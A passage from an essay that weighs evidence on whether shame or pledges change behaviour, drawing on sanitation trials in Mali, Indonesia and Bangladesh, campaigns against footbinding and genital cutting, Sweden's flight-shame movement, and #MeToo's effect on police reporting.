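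Most figures for open defecation rely on what people say, and people who have just learned that a habit is disgusting have a good reason to lie about it. Children's heights are harder to misreport. In *Effect of a community-led sanitation intervention on child diarrhoea and child growth*, Pickering, Djebbari and colleagues (2015) studied 121 villages in Mali a year and a half after the programme. In villages that had taken part, 65% of households had a private latrine, compared with 35% elsewhere, and 9% of women and 10% of men said they defecated in the open, compared with 33% of both in the other villages. Young children were taller for their age, by 0.18 of a standard deviation, and 35% were stunted, compared with 41%. But they had diarrhoea about as often (22% and 24%), which is surprising if cleaner surroundings made them grow.

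Results for diarrhoea vary elsewhere too. *Community-led strategies for communicable disease prevention and management*, a systematic review, describes a trial in Ethiopia in which the programme cut new cases among children by about a third.

Success did not always last or go as far as the celebrations implied. *Effect of eliminating open defecation on diarrhoeal morbidity*, a study of two districts in Kenya, reports that 97% of the villages in the Mali study were declared "open defecation free", but that some later returned to open defecation.

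### Villages where it backfired

Cameron, Olivia and Shah (2019), in *Scaling up sanitation*, followed about 2,000 households in 160 villages in East Java, Indonesia, for two years. Households in villages assigned to the programme were 2.4 percentage points more likely to build a toilet than those in the other villages, where 12.5% did. Children in the programme villages had far fewer roundworm eggs in their stools, but they were no taller or heavier. Only about two thirds of the villages chosen for the programme actually held the meeting, so these figures understate the programme's effect where the meeting took place.

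The programme led households to build more toilets in villages where people already took part in a lot of community activities. In less active villages, households built fewer toilets than in similar villages without the programme. An earlier working paper by Cameron reported that community life also suffered in these villages. The researchers didn't assign villages to be more or less active, so some other difference between them may explain the results. But Cameron and colleagues suggest that active villages could put social pressure on members who didn't join in. This fits Fricker's argument that reproach works only on people who care what the reproacher thinks. Kar and Chambers advise facilitators to start with small, close-knit villages.

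Who ran the meetings also mattered. Contractors working for the World Bank got results, while the local officials they had trained got none. Again, villages were not randomly assigned to one or the other, although the two sets looked similar beforehand.

### Motivation or money

If families know that open defecation is harmful but can't afford a latrine, shame will not help them much. Guiteras, Levinsohn and Mobarak (2015), in *Encouraging sanitation investment in the developing world*, tested this in 380 neighbourhoods, with more than 18,000 households, in a poor part of Bangladesh. Some neighbourhoods received a motivation campaign closely modelled on Kar's method and run by charities that had helped to create that method. Others received the same campaign plus vouchers, which families in the poorer three quarters of the population could win in a public lottery. A voucher covered 75% of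 the price of latrine parts, or about half the full cost including delivery and installation.

The campaign alone raised ownership of hygienic latrines, which seal the faeces in, by 1.6 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. In neighbourhoods where most of the eligible families won vouchers, the vouchers raised ownership by 22 points among the winners, and it also rose by 8.5 points among their neighbours who had won nothing.

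Guiteras and colleagues varied the share of winners to see how neighbours affect one another. Where a quarter of eligible families won, the losers were no more likely to own a hygienic latrine than families who had received the campaign alone. Where three quarters won, the losers were 6.9 percentage points more likely to own one, despite paying full price. Where half won, the losers were 8.8 percentage points less likely to defecate in the open than people in neighbourhoods with no programme. People followed their neighbours without anybody blaming them, and how many did so depended on how many neighbours had already changed.

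This result is a serious challenge to the view that shame can replace money. The campaign had less room to work here than in Mali, because 78% of households already had access to some kind of latrine. It also emphasised hygienic latrines, which cost more than the simplest pits, over ending open defecation. But access to latrines of any kind did not rise either. No neighbourhood received vouchers without the campaign, so we can't tell from the trial whether money would have worked as well on its own.

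### Does the shame fall on the poorest?

In a 2012 commentary, the public health researcher Jamie Bartram and colleagues argued that some of these programmes had violated individuals' rights for the sake of the community's health. Susan Engel and Anggun Susilo compared the Indonesian programme to public health campaigns under Dutch colonial rule. A family without land or savings can't build a latrine however ashamed it feels, so it remains a target for shaming after its neighbours have built theirs. McGary's conditions for blaming members of a group gave each member a way to avoid blame, which this family doesn't have.

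The Indonesian figures support the critics' point about cost. A toilet cost about $46, and fewer than 5% of the poorest quarter of households had enough savings to pay for one. Meetings run by World Bank contractors raised the share of better-off households that built toilets by about 7 percentage points, but did not raise it among the poorest quarter.

Kar and Chambers reply that the shaming comes from within the community, and they warn facilitators not to conclude too quickly that it is culturally insensitive. They also claim that poor people have the most to gain, since they suffer most from the diseases. On many of the maps, the poorest homes stand at the edge of the village, and the lines show richer families walking there to relieve themselves. In Hetauda in Nepal, poorer, lower-caste villagers saw this and warned the better-off to stop by the next morning. Kar and Chambers expect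 wealthier families to help by lending land, giving timber or sharing their latrines, and they tell facilitators to praise donors in public.

The point about the map is a good one. The map shows that some of the people with latrines at home, or with the means to build them, had been dirtying other people's surroundings, and it gives the poor a complaint of their own. The expectation of help looks weaker, at least in East Java. Kar and Chambers report that the simplest pit latrine may cost only three or four dollars, but many families evidently wanted or needed something better. Kar and Chambers also fear that subsidies will weaken people's own motivation, but the Bangladesh trial gives this little support, since families who received nothing built more when their neighbours were subsidised.

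Kar wants every household to stop defecating in the open, but in the pooled data from India, Indonesia and Mali, Cameron and colleagues found that children grew taller only once about half of a village's households had toilets, with no further gain above three quarters. The benefit was about 0.3 of a standard deviation in height. So most households need to take part, but perhaps not all. If the last quarter includes most of those who can't afford a latrine, the pressure on them causes the most distress for the least benefit. This estimate covers only height, and assumes that the programmes affected it through toilets alone. Full coverage may have other benefits, such as privacy for women who now have to wait for darkness. Still, the finding is a good reason for programmes to switch at some point from blowing whistles at people to giving them vouchers.

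### A promise in front of the neighbours

Kar's meetings combine disgust, information, public commitments and later pressure, and in the trials so far each village got all of these or none. In *Social and Financial Incentives for Overcoming a Collective Action Problem*, Bakhtiar, Guiteras and colleagues (2022) tried to separate some of these elements in the same part of Bangladesh. They divided the households of 107 villages into groups of about 15 neighbours. In 84 of the villages, health workers held three monthly meetings with each group about latrines and disease. Some of these villages had only the meetings, while others also had one of two kinds of pledge, one of two kinds of reward, or a combination.

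For the public pledge, the members of each group promised "before everyone present" at every meeting to do their best to install or improve hygienic latrines for themselves and their neighbours. For the private pledge, a member of each household said the same words to the health worker at home. The rewards were either money, at most $6.67, or a certificate from the local government. A household received its reward only if its own latrine passed inspection and enough of the group's other latrines did too.

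The table shows how much each addition raised the share of households with a hygienic latrine, compared with meetings alone. The ranges come from different ways of calculating the increase.

| | After about 3 months | After about 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | 7.5 to 12.5 points | 0.9 to 4.7 points (could be chance) |
| **Public pledge** | 4.2 to 6.3 points | 5.7 to 7.5 points |
| **Certificate** | No clear effect | No clear effect |
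| **Private pledge** | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The two pledges used the same words, so the public one must have worked because neighbours heard it. From it, each household learned that the others meant to act and would notice if it didn't. The households also seem to have spent their money with their neighbours in mind. After 15 months, those in the public pledge villages had better pit covers, which are outdoors and visible to neighbours, and fewer leaks and bad smells. Their slabs and water seals, which are inside, had improved much less.

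The group reward made each household's payment depend on its neighbours' behaviour, so it is a gentler version of the penalties that Levinson defended. Households in those villages reported more pressure than any others. But when the money stopped, families let their latrines deteriorate. People who pressure each other to earn a reward may not come to expect the behaviour for its own sake.

None of this changed how many people defecated in the open. Those who kept the promise mostly repaired latrines they already had. The difference between the effects of the pledge and the money after 15 months could be due to chance, and a coding error left only eight villages with meetings alone, which makes the comparisons less reliable. Still, the pledge cost almost nothing, and conflicts between neighbours over sanitation became slightly less common.

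The pledge gave the villagers a task without accusing anyone. If the forty colleagues promised at the Monday meeting to stop answering at night, each would have the same reason to keep the promise as the villagers had. But a gain of six percentage points would be only two or three people out of forty. A gain that size is worth having with latrines, because each extra one does some good, but it is not much use when 32 people have to stop at once.

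### Footbinding and cutting as conventions

A promise may be able to do more against genital cutting, if the political scientist Gerry Mackie is right about why families do it. In a 1996 article, he compared cutting with footbinding, the Chinese custom of tightly wrapping young girls' feet to keep them tiny. He argued that both began in societies where a few powerful men had many wives, and families competed to marry their daughters to these men by showing that the girls would be faithful. In his account, each custom spread down the social scale until every family expected it of a bride. After that, a family that stopped alone spoiled its daughter's chances of marriage, even if all the other families would also have preferred to stop.

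If he is right, families can only leave such a convention together, but it takes only enough families to marry among themselves. Suppose a hundred families promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Their children can now marry within the group, so the families lose little by keeping the promise. They also have a reason to recruit more families, because that gives their children a wider choice of spouses.

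Chinese reformers and Christian missionaries set up societies with this pledge in the late nineteenth century. Footbinding had lasted for centuries. In Ding county, south of Beijing, nearly all girls had bound feet in 1889, but almost none of those growing up thirty years later did. Some reformers did use shame, telling the Chinese that footbinding made their country a laughing stock abroad. But they were criticising a national custom, and the pledge gave parents a way to leave it.

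### Declarations in Senegal

Tostan, a charity that Molly Melching founded in Senegal in 1991, came to a similar method in a different way. It runs village classes for up to three years, covering health, human rights, reading and running small projects. In 1997, women who had taken the classes in the village of Malicounda Bambara announced that they would no longer cut their daughters. People in nearby villages were angry that they had not been consulted. Demba Diawara, a respected imam from another village, pointed out that families across the area intermarried, so one village couldn't decide this alone. He walked from village to village to talk to his relatives, and in 1998 thirteen villages made a joint declaration. Thousands of communities have since made similar declarations.

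Tostan's teachers try not to condemn anyone. They talk about health and rights, leave people to apply the ideas to cutting, and avoid the word "mutilation". This is partly politeness, but it also fits Mackie's explanation. If parents have a daughter cut so that she will be able to marry, they are doing what they think a loving parent should. Someone who accuses them of cruelty misunderstands their motives, so they have good reason to ignore the accusation.

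Long discussions may also help people discover that others have doubts. Prentice and Paluck (2020), in *Engineering social change using social norms*, argue that people guess at their group's norms and keep checking their guesses against what others say and do. They describe an American university where most students had misgivings about heavy drinking but thought their friends approved of it. After talking about this in groups, students drank less, and the effect was strongest among those most easily influenced by other people. In a discussion, unlike in a leaflet, people hear such doubts from the neighbours whose reaction they fear.

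Evaluators have found less cutting where Tostan has worked. A study for the Population Council compared villages before and after the programme with others that had not taken part, and mothers in the programme villages reported fewer cut daughters. A later evaluation for UNICEF reached a similar conclusion, although cutting had not stopped everywhere. But nobody had chosen the villages at random. Senegal also banned cutting in 1999, so a mother who had taken part in a public declaration had both social and legal reasons to tell an interviewer she had stopped. Rigmor Berg and Eva Denison reviewed studies of programmes against cutting in several African countries and found only eight with a comparison group, all of them weak.

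### Is cutting really a convention?

Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues tested the idea in Sudan and published the results in *Science* in 2015. Parents might not answer questions about genital cutting truthfully, so the researchers recorded which new pupils in 45 communities in the state of Gezira had henna on their feet. Families there usually have a girl cut before she starts school and decorate her feet with henna at the time.

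In Gezira, communities' rates of cutting were spread across the whole range, with no gap in the middle, and families that cut their daughters lived next to families that did not. If families only wanted to do what others do, nearly every community should have had almost universal cutting or almost none. Efferson and colleagues concluded that cutting there is not a pure coordination norm, and that families differ in how much they value it for its own sake.

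Defenders of Mackie can say that the relevant group is the families who intermarry, not the village, and that one village may contain two such groups. That may be so, but it makes the theory much harder to test. Researchers have also questioned the role of marriage. In Senegal and the Gambia, Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues found that the pressure to be cut came largely from other women, who might mock or exclude someone who had not been. If so, other people's expectations still matter, but a pledge about whom one's sons will marry would not address the women who apply most of the pressure.

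Mixed villages don't rule out social influence, either. Without blame, the invented department with four kinds of worker also settled into a stable mixture, even though every worker cared what the rest did. Later modelling by Efferson, Vogt and Ernst Fehr showed that when people differ in this way, it matters whom a programme recruits. If it signs up only the families readiest to stop, the change may not spread beyond them. A public declaration probably attracts those same families.

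Vogt and colleagues also tried to change people's values with films for Sudanese audiences about an extended family whose members argue over whether to cut the girls. Depending on the version, the arguments were about health and religion, marriage, or both. In a randomised experiment, the films improved people's attitudes towards uncut girls, and one version had a more lasting effect. The relatives who disagree are all decent people, so viewers could change sides without admitting that they had been bad parents. The researchers measured attitudes but not whether viewers' daughters were cut.

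Selim Gulesci and colleagues have asked whether a group might change in stages. In Somalia, many families have moved from infibulation, which closes most of the vaginal opening, to a less severe form of cutting. A family that makes this change departs less from what its neighbours expect than one that stops cutting altogether, so it risks less by moving early. The milder form could lead families to stop cutting, or it could become the new norm and make stopping harder. Health authorities oppose every form, and a campaign can hardly recommend one of them. But if critics condemn all forms equally, parents get no credit for choosing the less harmful one.

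### What ended footbinding?

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates doubt that pledges did much to end footbinding. They and their colleagues interviewed about 1,800 elderly women in rural China about their feet, their work as children and their marriages. In a 2017 book, Bossen and Gates argue that mothers bound their daughters' feet largely to keep them sitting still at spinning and other handwork, which earned money for the family, and stopped when factory-made yarn and cloth made this work worthless. In related research, the group found little sign that bound feet helped village girls marry into richer families.

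This weakens Mackie's account of the countryside, where most Chinese people lived. If Bossen and Gates are right, the societies may have been credited with a change that the textile mills caused. But the two explanations can be combined. Once a girl's spinning earned nothing, parents lost less by leaving her feet alone. As in the office model, that would have lowered the tipping point, so a smaller group of families could have led the rest to stop. The societies could then have succeeded in 1900 with a pledge that would have failed in 1800. Their success would still be weak evidence of what a pledge can do while a custom is profitable.

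### Fault or task

The programmes against open defecation lead villagers to blame themselves for making each other ill, then to take responsibility for stopping. Tostan asks people to take responsibility for ending a practice without blaming them for it, and this difference suits the practices. Everyone in a village can be disgusted by faeces without thinking of themselves as wicked, and a latrine removes the cause of the shame within days. But a woman can't undo having been cut. A campaign that calls female genital cutting shameful may hurt her more than it hurts the people who arranged it, and she is often the person who will decide whether her own daughters are cut.

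The evidence doesn't show that shame is what works for latrines or that kindness is what works for cutting. Apart from the Bangladeshi trials, the sanitation studies compared Kar's whole method with no programme at all. The evaluations of Tostan likewise compared a package of classes, discussions and declarations with no programme. No village got Kar's map and glass of water without the shame, or Tostan's classes with an accusation added.

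Information probably wasn't the main cause of change in Indonesia, where the sanitation programme made no difference to what people knew about the causes of diarrhoea. They already scored about five out of six. The shaming session alone can't explain why open defecation fell by 33 points in Mali and 2 in Indonesia, since both countries used much the same one. The most obvious difference between the two was that in Mali someone came back every month to ask how the village was getting on.

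## Public campaigns that blamed a group

Air travellers and men are groups with no meetings and no list of members, so nobody can check on their progress every month. A campaign reaches them through newspapers and social media, and each person hears it without knowing how the others have responded. Two such campaigns in the late 2010s were large enough for researchers to look for their effects in official statistics. Flight shame began in Sweden and criticised flying. #MeToo began in the United States with accusations against particular men, and soon raised questions about men in general.

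| | Flight shame | #MeToo |
|---|---|---|
| **Target of the blame** | Air travellers | Named men, many of them powerful, and by implication many others |
| **Source of the blame** | Activists, journalists, and travellers blaming themselves | Victims, journalists and other people on social media |
| **Complaint** | Emissions from flying | Sexual harassment and assault |
| **What a person could do at once** | Take the train or stay at home | Stop doing it, or object when others did; for victims, speak out or go to the police |

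### A better target than travellers?

Collins asks what well-off people in rich countries should do when their governments do too little about climate change. She thinks a group that can't make decisions can't have duties, so she is asking about each person's obligations.

One answer is that they should deal with their own emissions. Collins cites an estimate that the average American could offset a lifetime's emissions by giving $12,000 to projects such as planting trees or supplying efficient cooking stoves. But the price is low only because few people pay it, and the cheap projects would soon run out if everyone did.

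Collins thinks changing social norms is often a better use of effort, partly because it helps other methods work. Politicians say they would do more if voters wanted it, while voters wait for politicians to lead. Researchers call this the governance trap. Politicians who see that people already expect climate-friendly behaviour from one another have less to fear from acting. A law that fits what people think is proper is also more likely to last. Disapproval can also deter people more than a fine. When childcare centres in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, arguably because they now saw lateness as a service they could buy rather than a discourtesy.

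She then compares two kinds of norm. Under the first, people expect one another to cut or offset their own emissions, for instance by flying less or giving up meat. Under the second, people expect one another to challenge organisations that extract, burn, fund or invest in fossil fuels. Someone following the second norm might move their pension out of a fund that holds oil shares, tell friends why, and press the university where they work to sell its oil shares.

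Collins would put more effort into the second kind. It takes less willpower than changing personal habits. Many people who worry about the climate still fly because they feel they have to, and it is hard to give up a car in a place built for cars. It is also easier to tell when an organisation has complied, because a university either owns shares in coal companies or it doesn't, while nobody knows how few flights are few enough. The harm is easier to see, too. Campaigners against a large new coal mine in Australia could point to the danger to the Great Barrier Reef, but nobody can point to the damage from one family's holiday. Most people already think it wrong to do harm on a large scale, so campaigners don't need to persuade them of a new moral principle.

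Her proposal also suits a norm that requires mass opt-in. Someone who switches pension funds on her own achieves little but also loses little, so she needn't wait for others. The blame falls on organised groups, which Pettit's conditions allow us to hold responsible and which, unlike air travellers, can change course at a single board meeting.

Collins considers the objection that this argument is suspiciously convenient for well-off people, who would like to go on flying and put their effort elsewhere. She replies that she is advising people as they are, most of whom aren't saints and have friends who aren't interested. That seems a fair answer about where to begin, but it is less reassuring about what happens if the campaign succeeds. Companies will pass on some of the cost, and people who joined because they had to give up little may then object. Collins would keep norms about personal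 emissions but give them a smaller share of the effort.

Whichever norm people choose, they have to promote it in public. A person who quietly skips a flight changes nobody's expectations. If she announces it, her friends may decide she is showing off and not change their minds about flying.

### How Swedes became ashamed of flying

Sweden's flight-shame movement was a serious test of the first kind of norm. According to The Jakarta Post's *Sweden's air travel drops in year when flight shaming took off* (2020), the movement began in 2017, when the singer Staffan Lindberg pledged to stop flying. nordics.info's *Flygskam / Flight shame* dates the wider debate to spring 2018, when some Swedish journalists wrote about feeling ashamed to fly. Other well-known Swedes promised not to fly, and Greta Thunberg, the teenage climate campaigner, travelled to international meetings by train.

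The Swedish word *flygskam* means guilt about one's own flying, but English-language newspapers often wrote "flight shaming" instead, which people do to each other. Much of the original blame was therefore self-criticism by people who used to fly a lot. Listeners could hardly dismiss them as outsiders, the way Dutch students could dismiss American historians.

MyJoyOnline reports that Swedes also began to use a word for flying in secret, *smygflyga*, and one for boasting about train journeys. People hide their flights only if they expect disapproval, so a social norm must have begun to form in some circles. Ela argues in *Law and Norms in Collective Action* that social pressure can work even in large groups of strangers if people can see each other's behaviour. People who fly in secret escape that pressure, but they also make the new norm look more popular than it is.

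In a survey by the conservation charity WWF, quoted by the travel blog Live and Let's Fly, 23% of Swedes said they had avoided flying in the past year to reduce their effect on the climate. Passenger numbers fell much less. Swedavia, which runs ten Swedish airports, had a record 42 million passengers in 2018 and about 40 million in 2019, a fall of 4%. Domestic passengers fell by 9% and international passengers by 2%, according to FlightGlobal.

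The survey and the airports' figures may both be accurate. Someone who took the train once instead of flying could truthfully say she had avoided flying, and so could someone who seldom flew anyway. The airports also count foreign visitors. But anyone who judged the campaign by self-reports would have thought it far more successful than it was.

Inverse's *How to spread the campaign that made Swedes give up flying* credits the campaign with cutting international flights by 4% in a year. The airport operator Swedavia accepted that the climate debate had played a part, but also blamed a new tax on flying, the weak Swedish krona and a slowing economy. Passenger numbers had been growing since 2012 at about twice their usual rate, so a slowdown was perhaps to be expected.

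The people who did give up flying for the climate seem to have done so mainly for ethical reasons, according to nordics.info. They seem similar to the people in Alger's model who will act whatever others do. Such people can help start a change, but people who care what others do then have to follow them, and there is little sign that enough did.

### A tax in the same spring

Sweden introduced an aviation tax in April 2018, charging passengers 60 kronor (about €6) for a flight within Europe and up to 400 kronor for the longest flights. Because the tax began just as the debate about flight shame was growing, it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

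Stråle (2021), in *The Effects of the Swedish Aviation Tax on the Demand and Price*, estimated how many people would have flown abroad from Sweden without the tax. The estimate used a weighted average of passenger numbers in Denmark, Finland, Poland, Croatia and Belgium, an average that had closely followed Sweden's numbers in earlier years. In the first three months of the tax, 4.4% fewer people flew abroad from Sweden than estimated. By the summer of 2019 the gap was 11%, or about 565,000 people in three months.

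Higher ticket prices can explain the gap at first. Prices rose by about 10% in the second quarter after the tax took effect, and Stråle found that a 1% price rise reduced passenger numbers by about 0.76%. But the tax's effect on prices soon shrank while the gap in passengers widened. By the summer of 2019, higher prices could explain perhaps three of the gap's 11 percentage points.

Stråle suggests that the tax also worked as a signal that flying does damage. If so, the Swedish tax had the opposite effect to the Israeli fine, since people didn't treat paying it as permission to fly.

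The evidence that flight shame caused the other eight points is weak. Searches for Thunberg's name rose and fell in much the same way in the comparison countries as in Sweden. But search counts don't measure whether Swedes took her more seriously than Finns did, and she was only one part of the campaign. Stråle found that the effect of taxes on flying also grew over time in Norway and Austria, in years before the Swedish tax and the debate about shame, so the tax alone may explain the widening gap. The weak krona could also explain some of it, because it made foreign holidays more expensive for Swedes, and Stråle's comparison didn't account for exchange rates.

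Other languages soon had their own words for the feeling, including *Flugscham* in German and *vliegschaamte* in Dutch. Germany's airport association expected 2.9% fewer take-offs and landings in 2020. The pandemic then grounded most of the world's aircraft, so no one could tell whether the campaign would have spread.

### After the pandemic

International air travel in Sweden has recovered almost completely. If Swedes had come to think that they ought not to fly, fewer of them should have gone back to flying once they could. In December 2025, international travel was close to its 2019 level across Swedavia's airports, and 5% above it at Arlanda, Stockholm's main airport (Swedavia, 2026). Orban (2026), in *Stockholm Arlanda and Gothenburg Landvetter set October international passenger records*, reports that the two largest airports had their busiest October ever for international travel in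 2026, and that total traffic in November was about the same as a year earlier.

Domestic flying in Sweden was still 39% below its 2019 level in 2024, according to *Competitive situation within Swedish civil aviation 2025* (2025), a report by Transport Analysis, the government's transport policy agency. By December 2025 it had regained only about two thirds of its earlier passengers. Swedes gave up domestic flights the most in 2019, and the train is the obvious alternative to them, so we would expect a norm against flying to show up there.

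But there are plainer explanations. Transport Analysis points to video meetings, which have reduced business travel, and to fares, which have risen much faster than the cost of travelling by train or car. One domestic airline has stopped operating independently, which has reduced competition. In Kiruna and Luleå, in the far north, more people took domestic flights in December 2025 than in December 2019. Swedes seem to have given up flights mainly where there is a good alternative, which they might do for the climate or just to save money.

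Comparisons with neighbouring countries are inconclusive. Norway's airports had about 53 million passengers in 2025, against 54 million in 2019, according to Avinor (2026), which runs them. Statistics Finland's *Altogether 20.6 million passengers flew through Finnish airports in 2025* shows that passenger numbers at Helsinki in 2025 were still 22% below 2019, but Helsinki used to be a hub for flights to Asia, and Russia's closure of its airspace has hurt that business.

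The clearest trace of a norm against flying is in organisations' rules, and it is fading. Swedavia says in its report for 2025 that several Swedish municipalities and regions have changed their travel policies to allow flying. It also credits growth in the second half of the year to the government's decision to abolish the aviation tax. Swedavia runs airports, so it has reason to emphasise such decisions. Still, some public bodies had evidently discouraged flying in their rules and are now reversing that. I can't find a lasting change in behaviour here that can't be explained without shame.

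### Does blaming travellers let others off?

Some critics of flight shame think it suited airlines and governments, because while people argued about each other's holidays, nobody asked what the airlines were doing or why ministers allowed it.

Obradovich and Guenther's experiments offer little support for this. Thinking about their own emissions didn't discourage people from giving to an organisation's climate work, but it didn't encourage them either.

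In Sweden, criticism of travellers and demands on governments grew at the same time. Parliament had approved the tax in November 2017, before the debate about shame became widespread, so the debate can't have caused it. Politicians still wanted to go further once the debate was under way. In June 2019, at the height of the campaign, the finance minister, Magdalena Andersson, told a conference on aviation taxes that only taxes could pay for the costs of climate change, according to CAPA's *‘Flight Shame’ and the Jet Fuel Tax Threat*. Thunberg, the most famous Swede who refused to fly, directed her best-known reproach, "How dare you?", at leaders attending a United Nations summit.

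Ela gives two reasons why personal behaviour may be worth criticising. Individuals directly control an estimated 30 to 40% of carbon dioxide emissions in the United States, which is too much to ignore. And people who have made small changes at home may become more willing to support bigger ones, such as a carbon tax. Sweden's experience is weak evidence against this second prediction. If the shame of 2019 had built lasting support for making flying more expensive, the government should have found it harder to abolish the flight tax in 2025, although elections depend on many other things.

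Researchers could test this objection fairly easily by showing one group a message blaming travellers and another a message blaming airlines, and later asking both what they wanted the government to do. Until then, we can say only that the two kinds of blame did not obviously compete in Sweden.

### From one film producer to men in general

In October 2017, accusations of sexual misconduct against the film producer Harvey Weinstein became public. On 15 October the actor Alyssa Milano posted a tweet inviting anyone who had been sexually harassed or assaulted to say "Me too" online. Tarana Burke had first used the phrase in 2006, but after Milano's tweet it spread around the world within days.

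Some accusations in the #MeToo movement named individuals, and in its first year more than 200 prominent men in the United States lost positions of power over such allegations. Many women instead wrote "Me too" to say that they had been sexually harassed or assaulted, without naming anyone. As these posts accumulated, readers could infer that a few film producers and politicians couldn't have been responsible for them all, and that many offenders had to be ordinary colleagues, friends and relatives. The CDC, America's public health agency, estimates that 44% of women in the country experience sexual violence at some point in their lives.

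#MeToo came to address men as a group mainly by showing how common the problem was. Some people then addressed men directly. Within days of Milano's post, the Australian writer Benjamin Law used the hashtag #HowIWillChange to invite men to say what they would do differently. That invitation is close to forward-looking responsibility. Men could respond to it without accepting May and Strikwerda's argument that they were collectively responsible for rape.

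A man can stop harassing women regardless of what other men do, so the movement's main demand on offenders didn't require many people to act together. Objecting to a friend's behaviour is harder to do alone. Victims face a problem much more like the one in the office. A woman who reports a sex crime has to describe it repeatedly to people who may not believe her, and she may face retaliation. Most of the benefit goes to other people, because an arrest may prevent further crimes. Among victims in the United States who hadn't gone to the police, 17% of sex crime victims gave fear of retaliation as a reason, compared with 7% of victims of other violent crimes.

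### More reports to the police

In *The Effects of Social Movements*, Levy and Mattsson (2024) collected police figures from 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They used Google searches from October 2017 to identify where #MeToo was strong from the start and where it was weak. They compared reports of sex crimes with reports of other crimes, before and after the movement began. Reports of sex crimes rose by about 13% relative to other crimes in countries with a strong movement, and by about 2%, which could be chance, in countries with a weak one.

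The difference between the two, about 10%, is their estimate of the movement's effect in its first six months, or roughly 26,000 extra reports in the 16 countries with strong movements. By this strict method the result just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but other methods and separate American data gave similar results. In a newer version, Levy and Mattsson (2025) report that the effect lasted until their data ended, 15 to 27 months after the movement began.

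Levy and Mattsson found no sign that reports rose because men were committing more crimes, perhaps in anger at the movement. Reports also rose for crimes committed before October 2017, which the movement can't have caused. In surveys at 21 American universities, the share of students who said they had been sexually assaulted in a given year was 1.4 percentage points lower after the movement began than in 2015. The share of assaults that victims reported to the university rose by five points, an increase of about 40%. The surveys had no comparison group of universities that #MeToo hadn't reached, so other changes may have contributed to these differences.

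In the American data, reporting rose by about as much for black victims as for white ones, and by similar amounts in richer and poorer places, although commentators had complained that the movement served mainly white, well-off women. Reporting rose less in counties where more people had voted for Donald Trump.

The effect on offenders is less clear. In the United States, reports of sexual assault that led to an arrest rose by 4%, while reports that didn't lead to one rose by 10%. Many of the new reports were of older crimes, which may be harder for the police to act on.

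### What changed people's minds

Victims seem to have gone to the police more often because they took what had happened to them more seriously. Among students who hadn't reported an assault, the share who said it wasn't serious enough to report fell by 13 percentage points between 2015 and 2019. In Ipsos surveys in October 2018, 54% of Americans said they had a clearer view of what counts as sexual harassment, and 24% of those with jobs said #MeToo had made them realise they might have been victims of it at work.

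People's expectations of others changed much less. Levy and Mattsson used a survey that asked the same Americans in 2016 and again in 2018 and early 2019 whether women who complain about harassment cause more problems than they solve. The number who agreed did not fall. Women students had become less confident that their university would take a report seriously. This is puzzling if, as Bicchieri thinks, a norm is partly a belief about how others will respond. Perhaps victims had always thought that people ought to report serious crimes, and now counted more of their own experiences as serious, so the same norm applied to more cases.

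The movement met some resistance. In France, where many people used a blunter hashtag that means roughly "expose your pig", both the movement and the reaction against it were strong. A 2018 Morning Consult poll asked American women whether the movement represented their interests. Among those who had voted for Hillary Clinton, yes led no by 62 percentage points, while slightly more Trump voters said no than yes. But Americans' opinion of women who complain didn't harden overall between 2016 and early 2019. These surveys are at least seven years old, so they can't show whether opinion has changed since.

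### Did men change?

Most of the good evidence on #MeToo concerns the people making accusations. It is harder to measure what the accused group did, because men who harass women rarely say so in surveys. The fall in assaults at the 21 universities is one hint. The economist Germain Gauthier also used the delay between crimes and reports in four American cities to estimate how many crimes went unreported. He estimated that after #MeToo, reporting rose and the number of sex crimes fell. His result depends on assumptions about how delayed reporting relates to never reporting, but it is consistent with the fall at the universities.

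Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Scandal, Social Movement, and Change*, found that after the Weinstein scandal, Hollywood producers who had worked with him became about 35% more likely to work with female writers, compared with producers who had not. McGary's account of liability would lead us to expect this, because people with ties to a wrongdoer have the strongest reason to show that they have broken with him. But the comparison doesn't show how the industry as a whole changed, because it measures only the difference between the two groups of producers.

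Companies also changed their rules. *Do Social Movements Spur Corporate Change?* reports a rise in contract terms that let a company dismiss its chief executive over sexual misconduct. These terms bind only the people who sign them, but unlike a hashtag, they don't depend on continued attention. Levy and Mattsson describe a study of French workplaces, which found that women became more likely to leave jobs with a culture of abuse, while the workplaces themselves stayed much the same. The women had decided to put up with less, but the men apparently hadn't changed their behavior.

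It is unclear how much of this came from blame. Levy and Mattsson couldn't separate the effect of accusations against famous men from that of ordinary people's stories. They doubt that the Weinstein case caused the change alone, because earlier accusations against men at least as famous, such as the comedian Bill Cosby, hadn't led to a large, lasting rise in public interest. The difference in October 2017 was that a great many people said at the same time that it had happened to them too, using a phrase that accused nobody by name.
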